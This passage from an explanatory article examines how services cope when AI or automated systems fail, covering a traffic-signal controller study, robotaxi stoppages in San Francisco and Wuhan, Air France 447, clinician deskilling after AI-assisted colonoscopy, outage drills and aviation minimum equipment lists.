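| None | 23.5 s | 77.5 s | 9.26 |
| 10% | 28.4 s | 76.8 s | 9.98 |
| 50% | 47.9 s | 76.2 s | 10.15 |
| All | 72.4 s | 74.9 s | 10.31 |

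Without the language model, an ambulance waits three times as long as before, about as long as any other vehicle. The average wait for all vehicles falls slightly, probably because the others no longer have to give way. A traffic manager who watched only that average would think the failure had improved the junction. The gain in throughput is doubtful, because a separate test in which Payra and colleagues removed the emergency objective gave 9.31 vehicles per interval instead of 10.31, although the emergency wait was 72.4 seconds in both tests.

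The design of the fallback explains much of this harm. It sends the controller a list of zeros, which is also what the controller receives when there is no emergency, so the software acts as if no ambulance is coming even when that is unknown. Giving the dispatcher four buttons, one for each road, might avoid most of the loss. Payra and colleagues note that simple rules could fill in the list in place of the language model, but they do not report testing this. The failures they tested were also random, whereas a real outage might come during a storm, when many ambulances are on the road.

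In the same study, a fixed signal timetable was simpler than the SIGMA fallback, which is a learned controller, but it performed worse. Emergency vehicles waited 91.2 seconds on average under the timetable, about 19 seconds longer than under SIGMA. The timetable also let through fewer than half as many vehicles.

### Does deterministic mean safe?

People often defend rule-based fallbacks because they are *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Testers can trust that an input that worked yesterday will work today, investigators can reproduce a failure exactly, and engineers can sometimes prove what a simple controller will do. But a deterministic system also repeats its errors. If the pharmacy's keyword filter misses a report of a double dose, it will miss the same message every time the customer sends it.

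Payra and colleagues' results show that a controller can be less sensitive to a change in traffic and still perform worse. When they increased traffic by 20%, ambulance waits rose by about 2% with the fixed timetable and 7% with SIGMA. By these figures, however, ambulances would wait about 93 seconds with the timetable and about 25 with SIGMA.

Deterministic software can also cause a crash by acting on a wrong sensor reading. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The original version relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Although MCAS was not a fallback, a fallback that relied on one sensor would have the same weakness. The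 designers of Auto GCAS, by contrast, required it to stay inactive when a subsystem it depended on had failed. This works when a pilot is still flying, but a fallback that has taken over completely can't simply switch itself off.

Free text causes a more basic problem, because nobody can write down the safe set. The braking proof relies on distance and speed, which sensors can measure, and on laws of motion, which predict where the car will be next. If a customer writes, "My husband has been sleepy since he started the new tablets," no instrument can measure how close the situation is to disaster, and no equation can predict his condition an hour later. The nearest equivalent to braking is to pass the message to a pharmacist. But a pharmacist, like the hospital's nurses, can read only so many messages a day, whereas a car's brakes will usually work again the next time.

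Engineers can still put firm limits on the actions that follow from a text. The pharmacy's software could refuse any refund that exceeds the price paid, goes to a card other than the original, or repeats an earlier refund for the same order, whether a large model, a small model or a person approved it. *GURU* (2026) proposes a more elaborate version for engineering work, in which learned agents do the demanding tasks, validated calculation software backs them up, and a rules engine chooses between the two. Such limits can stop a double refund, but they can't establish whether the customer was entitled to a refund or stop a reply that wrongly tells her a double dose is harmless.

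## Why did driverless taxis that stopped as a precaution still cause harm?

When a driverless taxi has a problem, it usually stops. Like other runtime-assurance designs, this replaces a complex action with a simple one. But stopping protects people only if the car is safe where it stops and someone can come for it. In San Francisco in 2023, a taxi dragged a pedestrian along the road as it pulled over after a collision. In San Francisco in 2025 and Wuhan in 2026, many taxis stopped at once, blocking ambulances or leaving passengers stuck inside.

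### Where a car may stop

A driverless car reaches its minimal risk condition, usually a standstill, through a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which it normally starts by itself. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues United Nations working papers on vehicle rules, summarises a British paper that discusses possible reasons for the manoeuvre. These include a collision, a fault, a remote command to switch off the driving system, conditions the system can't handle, and a human user who doesn't take over when asked.

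According to an earlier session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a UN expert group preferred "minimal" to "minimum" because the manoeuvre depends on the road and on the best solution available. The term therefore means only the least risky stop possible in the circumstances, which may still be dangerous.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways while a person sits in the driver's seat. If that person ignores a request to take over, then after at least ten seconds the car slows down, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s², and turns on its hazard lights. At 4 m/s², a car needs about 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h, the original speed limit for these systems, and about 163 metres from 130 km/h, the limit since 2023. The original version had the car stop in its lane, but later amendments let suitably equipped cars change lanes first.

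The UN's newer rules also cover cars with nobody in the driver's seat. The UN's vehicle forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent draft Regulation 185 to the treaty's members on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027, later than UN News expected in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), which put the date about a month after the vote. The United States and China don't belong to the treaty. A parallel text for countries outside it, Global Technical Regulation 26, applies only where a country writes it into national law.

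The new texts set out when a car must reach a *mitigated risk condition* but not how it gets there or where it ends up, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarises a proposal for the official guidance. The proposal's examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering society SAE, would make clear that a car leaving its permitted conditions must aim for a safe place that complies with traffic rules, whether or not it has a human user to fall back on, though the car may still fail to find such a place.

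### Cruise, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over out of traffic. As the taxi pulled over, it dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, 20 feet (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

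After a minor scrape, pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane. In this case the car needed to stay where it was, but its software had lost track of the pedestrian and selected a manoeuvre based on the same faulty reading of events.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and officials said the company had not shown them the whole video. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

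An engineer might conclude from this crash that a driverless car should stay stopped in an uncertain situation until a person has reviewed it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, already had a similar rule for dark traffic lights.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a request for remote staff to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. The staff advise the car but don't steer it.

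This worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the passenger side of robotaxi services, that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the early afternoon. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above usual. Staff fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for replies. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots. Service resumed the next day.

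Waymo said in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It said it had introduced the confirmation check "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, and was now adapting it to its current scale.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made a total of 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Even if every long stop was at a dark signal, the cars made at least three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings without a long stop. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo gave no figure for a normal Saturday, so outsiders can't tell how many stops the blackout added. The total also doesn't distinguish two-minute stops from fifty-minute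 ones.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that the most serious harm came from at least three Waymo cars that hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's filing had mentioned only two cars that first responders moved by hand, although its representative had acknowledged in January a "small number of instances" of obstruction. The Authority's count of at least 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentage, but its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis probably refers to stops rather than cars.

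Moving the cars was also slow. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and at least once emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The same surge had left cars in the road, so this was a common-cause failure.

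Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no sign of a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, disputed that the blackout was a rare event nobody could plan for. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). According to Waymo's filing, staff received the cars' requests but answered them late, whereas some experts had suspected at first that the cars had lost their mobile connection.

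The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether such a wait counts as a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he says he has pushed for four years to add a minimum standard to SAE's definition of the term. On SAE's scale of automation, a level 3 car relies on a human to take over when it has trouble, while a level 4 car does not. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, which no human driver would do, arguably belongs in level 3.

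### How a queue becomes a traffic jam

An invented example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 400 cars are driving in a blackout, and ten remote staff each need one minute per request, so together they can answer 600 an hour. In the afternoon, each car sends one request an hour, for a total of 400 an hour, and most cars wait little more than a minute.

In the evening the streets get darker and more crowded, and each car sends three requests per hour of driving. If all 400 cars kept driving, they would send 1,200 requests an hour, twice what the staff can answer. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when the cars still driving send 600 an hour. At that point 200 cars are driving and the other 200 are stopped, each waiting about 20 minutes per request.

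| Situation | Requests each car makes per hour of driving | Staff time per request | Cars standing still | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 1 | 60 s | about 7 | about 1 min |
| Evening | 3 | 60 s | about 200 | about 20 min |
| Evening, harder scenes | 3 | 90 s | about 267 | about 40 min |

Most of the jam forms early, with about 157 cars standing after half an hour and about 190 after an hour. A company that takes 55 minutes to suspend its service, as Waymo did on 20 December, would act after nearly all of the jam had formed. The last row of the table shows how delays can also cause further delays. If the stationary cars make junctions harder to judge, staff take longer over each request and the queue grows again.

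The example is too optimistic because it treats every car as independent. Smith noticed in images from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car at the back may get its answer first and still be unable to move, so staff may need to free one particular car before the rest. Judging by the wider industry, he suspects that companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when too many arrive, but he had no inside knowledge of Waymo's.

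When a single driverless taxi needs help from staff, it is sensible for it to stop and wait, because someone usually answers promptly and other drivers can go around the car. But when one event causes hundreds of taxis to request help from the same staff at once, answers can take much longer, and the stopped cars can block traffic.

### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo has since made two changes to address the queue. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, so managers can act earlier. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they ask less often. In the invented example, returning the evening rate from three requests an hour to one would remove the jam without extra staff. Doubling the staff would also remove most of it, but the company would have to keep ten more people available for an event that may happen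 once a year.

The second change might not work after an earthquake that took down mobile coverage. The cars presumably learn over a network that their region is marked, so newly affected cars might not receive the message, and they could not reach the remote staff either. Waymo also said at the March hearing that it was training more hotline staff and ranking operational problems by urgency. It declined to say how many remote staff it has for each car or when it would add more.

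California's regulators divided responsibility for driverless taxis in a way that left a gap. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and it approved a large expansion of Waymo's territory on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout. The CPUC then had to approve Waymo's passenger safety plan for the same expansion. San Diego's public transport agency objected that Waymo cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, and cited the blackout as an example.

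In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff ruled on 14 August that this objection fell outside their authority because the DMV is responsible for road safety. They had asked Waymo in May for more information about protecting riders during disruptions, and they approved the plan after receiving it. Staff made their decision after the blackout but left road safety to the DMV, which had made its own decision before the blackout.

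The UN's rules have a similar gap. In spring 2026, the working group behind them listed remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects that the first version did not address, according to papers on GlobalAutoRegs. In October, a British paper suggested that the group might develop requirements for how a car performs when expected remote support doesn't come.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure and said that nobody was hurt. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that a traffic officer in a video published by the news outlet The Paper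 said at least 100 cars were involved. The cause was still under investigation, according to Reuters.

Baidu said much less, and had made no public statement when the first reports appeared. A customer service representative claimed to know nothing of a widespread malfunction, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, while an automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought lost communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. His explanation is plausible, because a lost connection could stop many cars at once, but so could a bad software update or a wrong command from the central system.

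*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed his trip as active, and customer service didn't answer. He could open the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Online videos showed that other cars in the fleet had been hit from behind, so the lack of injuries may be partly due to luck.

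Lu also said that his car left the main carriageway once the in-car emergency service responded. If so, the car could still move and had a safer stopping place within reach the whole time. Nobody has explained publicly why it didn't go there first. Zhu argued that cars in this situation should pull over.

A *fleet-wide fallback*, in which one cause makes every car stop at once, can barely show up in statistics about individual cars. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each stops in a live lane for ten minutes once a month. On average, fewer than one car is blocking a lane at any moment, and a single recovery crew could probably cope. If the whole fleet then stops for two hours one evening, that adds 120,000 minutes of stopped time, as much as the individual stops add in a year. The yearly average only doubles, but for those two hours the same crew has to deal with 1,000 stopped cars.

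Chinese authorities reacted more strongly than California's. A few weeks later they suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide, Gioino reports, citing Bloomberg. Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* also reports the halt and says it prompted reviews across the industry. Freezing fleet sizes limits how many cars can stop together in a future incident, but it doesn't by itself change what the existing cars do when they lose their connection, if that was the cause.

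### Would driving on have been worse?

Waymo's cars were cautious because a junction without working lights is dangerous, particularly at night with impatient drivers, and a car that misjudges it can kill someone. Most of the delays on 20 December were much less serious than a fatal collision. The confirmation check may have prevented collisions, which critics leave out if they count only the blocked roads.

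Waymo has not published the numbers needed to tell whether stopping prevented any harm. Suppose its cars requested confirmation 1,500 times that evening, and crossing without an answer would have injured someone once in 10,000 attempts. Driving on would then have caused 0.15 injuries on average, which seems a smaller harm than delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking two fire crews. If crossing would have injured someone once in 500 attempts, the average would be three injuries, and waiting looks much more reasonable.

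The most useful figure would be how often remote staff refused a car's request to cross. If they approved 999 requests out of 1,000, nearly all the waiting achieved nothing. If they refused one in twenty, the checks were needed, and Waymo's new instruction to cross dark junctions "more decisively" could cause crashes. Investigators would also need the place and length of every stop, the delay to each emergency vehicle, and the rate of collisions and near misses among cars that crossed without requesting approval. Human drivers' collision rate at the same junctions that night would show how dangerous the junctions were.

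Instead of crossing or waiting in the road, a car could also have pulled over to the kerb before the junction, as Waymo eventually instructed its fleet to do, and Waymo could have stopped accepting passengers earlier. Whether the cars in Wuhan could have pulled over depends on what failed. A car that has lost only its connection can probably drive to the roadside, but one whose sensors are no longer reliable may have to stop where it is.

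Regulators may not receive such data even under the new UN rules. The rules require a report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition that it needed to reach. As SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out, they don't require one when the car reaches that condition in an unsafe place or causes conflicts with other traffic on the way. If a taxi stopped as its designers intended, in the fast lane of an elevated road, the stop could therefore go unreported.

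## Can people take over when the AI is switched off?

Many fallbacks rely on a person. The pharmacy's filter passes doubtful messages to a pharmacist, and Waymo's cars wait for remote staff, who fell behind when too many cars sent requests at once. These fallbacks work only if people are available and can still do the work.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the assumption that people can take over becomes less reliable as automation improves. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. An experienced operator brings the process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Operators who only monitor the computer gradually lose this skill and may become beginners again. They also take over only when something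 is already wrong, when controlling the process takes more skill than usual.

People can fail to replace a switched-off AI because there are too few of them, they are out of practice, or they don't know what is happening when they take over. Hiring more staff fixes the shortage, but it doesn't help much with the other problems if the new staff have never done the work by hand.

### Too few people

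If an AI system handles a share *a* of requests and staff handle the rest, an outage multiplies the staff's work by 1/(1 − *a*). Their work doubles if the AI's share is 50%, and rises to ten times as much at 90% and twenty times at 95%. A company that raises the AI's share from 90% to 95% and cuts its staff to match doubles the load on each remaining person in an outage.

Suppose a service receives 100 requests an hour. The AI answers 90, and the staff answer the other ten but could manage 12. A four-hour outage leaves 352 requests unanswered. If the staff have to clear that backlog themselves, at two extra requests an hour, they will need more than a week of round-the-clock work. The AI could clear it faster once it is back, but by then an urgent message may be four hours old. Britain's air traffic staff had a similar problem in 2023, when they could enter flight plans by hand but not fast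 enough for normal traffic.

YouTube had the opposite shortage in March 2020, when the pandemic sent its human reviewers home. Normally, its software flags suspect videos and people decide whether to remove many of them. The company responded by letting the software remove more videos without human review. The software could handle the volume, but it made more mistakes.

YouTube reported removing about 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter. Uploaders appealed about 325,000 of the April to June removals, and YouTube restored about half of the appealed videos, up from about 25% in the previous quarter. Appeals also roughly doubled, so restorations roughly quadrupled while removals less than doubled.

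The restored videos were only about 1.4% of all removals, but this is the minimum error rate because most people didn't appeal. If 5% of the unappealed removals were also wrong, that would be another 550,000 videos.

In August 2020, YouTube said it had been forced to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and had chosen too much to protect users. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. It also put extra staff on appeals and mostly avoided giving penalty strikes for videos that no person had reviewed. This was a reasonable choice for videos because YouTube could put them back, but it would be a poor model for a service whose mistakes are permanent.

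### Doctors without their AI assistant

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors get worse at working without AI once they use it regularly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. As part of a trial, they switched it on for some days and off for others.

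The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without it, they found one in 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

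Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that something other than the software may explain the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

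The results from days with the software on add to this doubt. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than before they had any AI. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both figures. Doctors could also have become less attentive whether the software was on or off.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with any polyp of at least 5 mm, adenoma or not, so only changes within each row of this table are comparable.

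| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Unaided after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but once it was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were no different from before. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage, but they are compatible with a fall of about five points after AI, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

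Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore fade once doctors work without AI for a while. That is little help in an outage, because people will have been using their AI assistant until it failed, like the doctors in Poland.

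A Japanese study by Okumura's group is more reassuring, because its doctors used AI in some examinations and not in others over the same period. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In examinations without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study was done at one centre by a team that included developers of the software. Three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

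The evidence for skill loss in medicine comes largely from the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of it. In a reply to letters about their paper, Budzyń and colleagues said the study was meant to generate hypotheses. Even so, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a US survey cited in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

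There is less evidence from other jobs, and few studies directly measure how workers perform during an AI outage. The closest result for programmers is about learning. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* describes an experiment in which Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. The study came from Anthropic and had 52 participants, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*. Programmers who let AI write the code scored about 17 points lower on a test of understanding than those who worked without it. Those who asked the AI to explain things did better.

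The experiment suggests that people who start work after the AI arrives may never learn some of what they would need in an outage. Bainbridge reported the same concern in 1983, when former manual operators were using their old skills to monitor the first automated plants. Their successors could not be expected to have those skills. The experiment doesn't show that experienced programmers forget how to program.

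### Air France 447

Even a skilled person needs to know what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from a computer has to act without this preparation.

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, traces the crash to a brief loss of airspeed data. Two co-pilots were at the controls at about 35,000 feet while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected without reliable readings.

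The flight computers also switched to a degraded mode. Normally, they keep a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft *stalls*, meaning its wings no longer produce enough lift. The degraded mode lacked this protection, and the aircraft also rolled more readily when the pilot moved the stick. He had to fly by hand while the aircraft handled differently from usual, and neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying at high altitude.

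The pilot pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The ice blockage had cleared by around that time. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it.

The warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured airspeed had become so low that the computers rejected the data they needed to detect a stall. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid again and the warning came back. The crew could have thought that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

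The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled and so never tried to recover.

Other crews had lost airspeed readings at cruising altitude and landed safely, so a sudden handover doesn't have to end this way. The BEA recommended regular training in manual flying, including stalls at high altitude. But training alone would not have fixed the stall warning, which stopped when the danger was greatest.

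The autopilot at least made it obvious that it had stopped. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to handle, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A language model that gives wrong answers in a confident tone hides its failure. Assigning somebody to watch for this is not enough, because research Bainbridge cites found that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

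### How good are drills?

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or train on a simulator where that is impossible. She knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there to stop them. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend that hospitals schedule periods when doctors work or do simulations with the AI off, and keep separate records of how well they perform with and without it.

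The Polish results raise a problem for this remedy. After AI was introduced, the doctors there still did 47% of their examinations without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, even that much unaided work didn't prevent it. One likely reason is that a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out. Bainbridge argued that people develop working knowledge only by using it and seeing how well it worked. Drills should therefore show people what they missed. The hospital from the earlier example could have its nurses sort old messages with known outcomes.

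Nobody has established how often people need to practise. If the Polish doctors did lose skill, they lost it within about three months, which would make a yearly drill too rare for that kind of work. An operator can find a suitable interval by testing some staff after one month without practice, others after three and others after six, then scheduling drills before the point at which scores usually fall below the pass mark.

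The drill should also put people under the load they would face in an incident. Nurses who sort 40 old messages correctly on a quiet morning haven't shown that they can cope with 42 new ones every hour while the phones ring. The drill should last as long as a plausible outage, because tired people make more mistakes. Staff should also work without any database that would fail along with the AI.

Staff should also start without being told what has gone wrong, so that the drill tests awareness as well as skill. This is safer in a simulation than in live work, because operators would stop trusting a system if managers faked its failures too often, as Bainbridge warned. She also pointed out that trainers can't simulate faults nobody has thought of, so people need to practise general problem-solving as well as set responses.

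The pass mark should depend on how much harm is tolerable in that function, and the drill needs enough difficult cases to show whether staff meet the standard. Suppose the hospital requires nurses to find 90% of urgent messages and plants 20 of them in a drill, with a pass mark of 18. A nurse who normally finds only 80% would still pass about one time in five, and a nurse who normally finds 90% would fail about one time in three. With 100 urgent messages and a pass mark of 86, each error would happen less than one time in ten.

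### Proof before the AI takes over

A stricter policy would require an organisation to demonstrate its human fallback before an AI takes over a service, such as by running the service for 72 hours without the AI, at a realistic load and within agreed error limits. Otherwise, an organisation can easily write "we will switch to manual" in its plan, and the first real test may come during an incident. If the organisation fails the demonstration, it can limit how much work it gives the AI while it still has the staff to do the rest.

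A test of whether staff can take over from the AI is easiest to pass before launch, because they still do the work every day. Three years later, many of them may have left, and their replacements may have worked only alongside the AI. The original test would then provide little assurance, so the organisation would have to repeat it with its current staff.

The main objection to keeping enough people ready is the cost. Suppose a service costs €10 million a year in wages when people do everything. With AI it costs €1 million in wages and €1 million for the AI, a saving of €8 million. Paying the people the company no longer needs a fifth of their old wages to stay trained and on call would use up €1.8 million of that saving. With two days of outages a year, this is worthwhile only if those people prevent at least €900,000 of harm per day of outage. A shop would probably rather close for two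 days, while a hospital might well find the cost justified.

The organisation can reduce the cost by keeping people ready only for work that can't wait. The pharmacy needs somebody who can read urgent messages at any hour, but it doesn't need a reserve team for refunds.

Some skills may be safe to lose. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" and asked which skills doctors need to keep. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, also quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, who is less worried. He once feared that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer need to, because they can handle many of those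 complications without open surgery.

Chehade's example supports giving up an old skill when people can use the new tools to handle the complications those tools cause. It is less convincing for outages, when the tool is unavailable. If a surgical robot stops in the middle of an operation, the team has to finish without it.

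## How are the permitted conditions of a fallback set for each function?

A small model may be fit to summarise a patient's record but unfit to change her prescription, even if it gets 2% of each wrong. A doctor who reads the summaries with the records open might correct nine mistakes in ten, leaving about two bad summaries in every 1,000. If the model sends its prescription changes straight to the pharmacy, 20 patients in every 1,000 could get the wrong treatment. A single approval for the whole service would be too strict for summaries or too loose for prescriptions, so the hospital should approve the model separately for each function.

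The approval also depends on what the model may do with its output. Drafting a prescription change for a doctor to sign is a separate function from making the change, and it has its own hazards, such as a tired doctor signing without reading.

### From hazards to an operating envelope

An operator starts by listing the functions, and should list parts of a job separately if they could need different limits. For example, "handling patient messages" is too broad, because it covers sorting, answering, booking and prescribing.

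For each function, the operator then asks what harm would follow if the output were wrong, late or missing. If messages are sorted wrongly, an urgent one goes unread. If they are sorted late, a nurse reads about chest pain six hours after the patient wrote. On a quiet day, a missing result can be the least harmful of the three, because the nurses can see that the messages are unsorted and read them all. For repeat prescriptions, a day's delay hardly matters to a patient with two weeks of tablets left, but can be dangerous for someone on their last dose of insulin.

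The next step is to set a limit on each harm, preferably before anyone looks at how well the substitutes perform. A hospital that already knows its small model misses two urgent messages a day will be tempted to call two acceptable. A hospital that sets its limits first might allow one extra missed urgent message per incident, an hour's delay in reading a flagged message, and no lost messages.

Finally, the operator determines the operating envelope, meaning the conditions under which a substitute stays within those limits. The envelope should specify the inputs, load, duration, permissions, staffing and permitted users, as well as the exit conditions, which state when the substitute must stop and what replaces it. Without exit conditions, staff who reach the time limit have to improvise the next step.

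### What an airliner may fly without

Aviation has a detailed version of this method. By default, everything in an aircraft's approved design must work before takeoff, so a broken landing light would ground the aircraft even for a daytime flight. An airline can avoid this with a *minimum equipment list*, which names the items that may be out of order and the conditions for flying without them. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) sets out the US rules. An airline bases its list on a master list for the aircraft type, and its own list may be stricter than the master list but not looser.

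The row below is for distance measuring equipment, which shows pilots how far they are from a radio beacon on the ground. The remark in the last column is the FAA's example of acceptable wording, but the repair category and the two numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Repair category | Number installed | Number required for dispatch | Remarks or exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance measuring equipment | C | 2 | 0 | May be inoperative provided flight remains below FL 240 |

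Category C gives the airline ten calendar days to repair the fault, not counting the day the crew found it. If they recorded it on 26 January, the time runs out at the end of 5 February. Category B allows three days, category D allows 120, and the remarks give the interval for category A. The next two columns show that the aircraft carries two sets and may leave with neither working.

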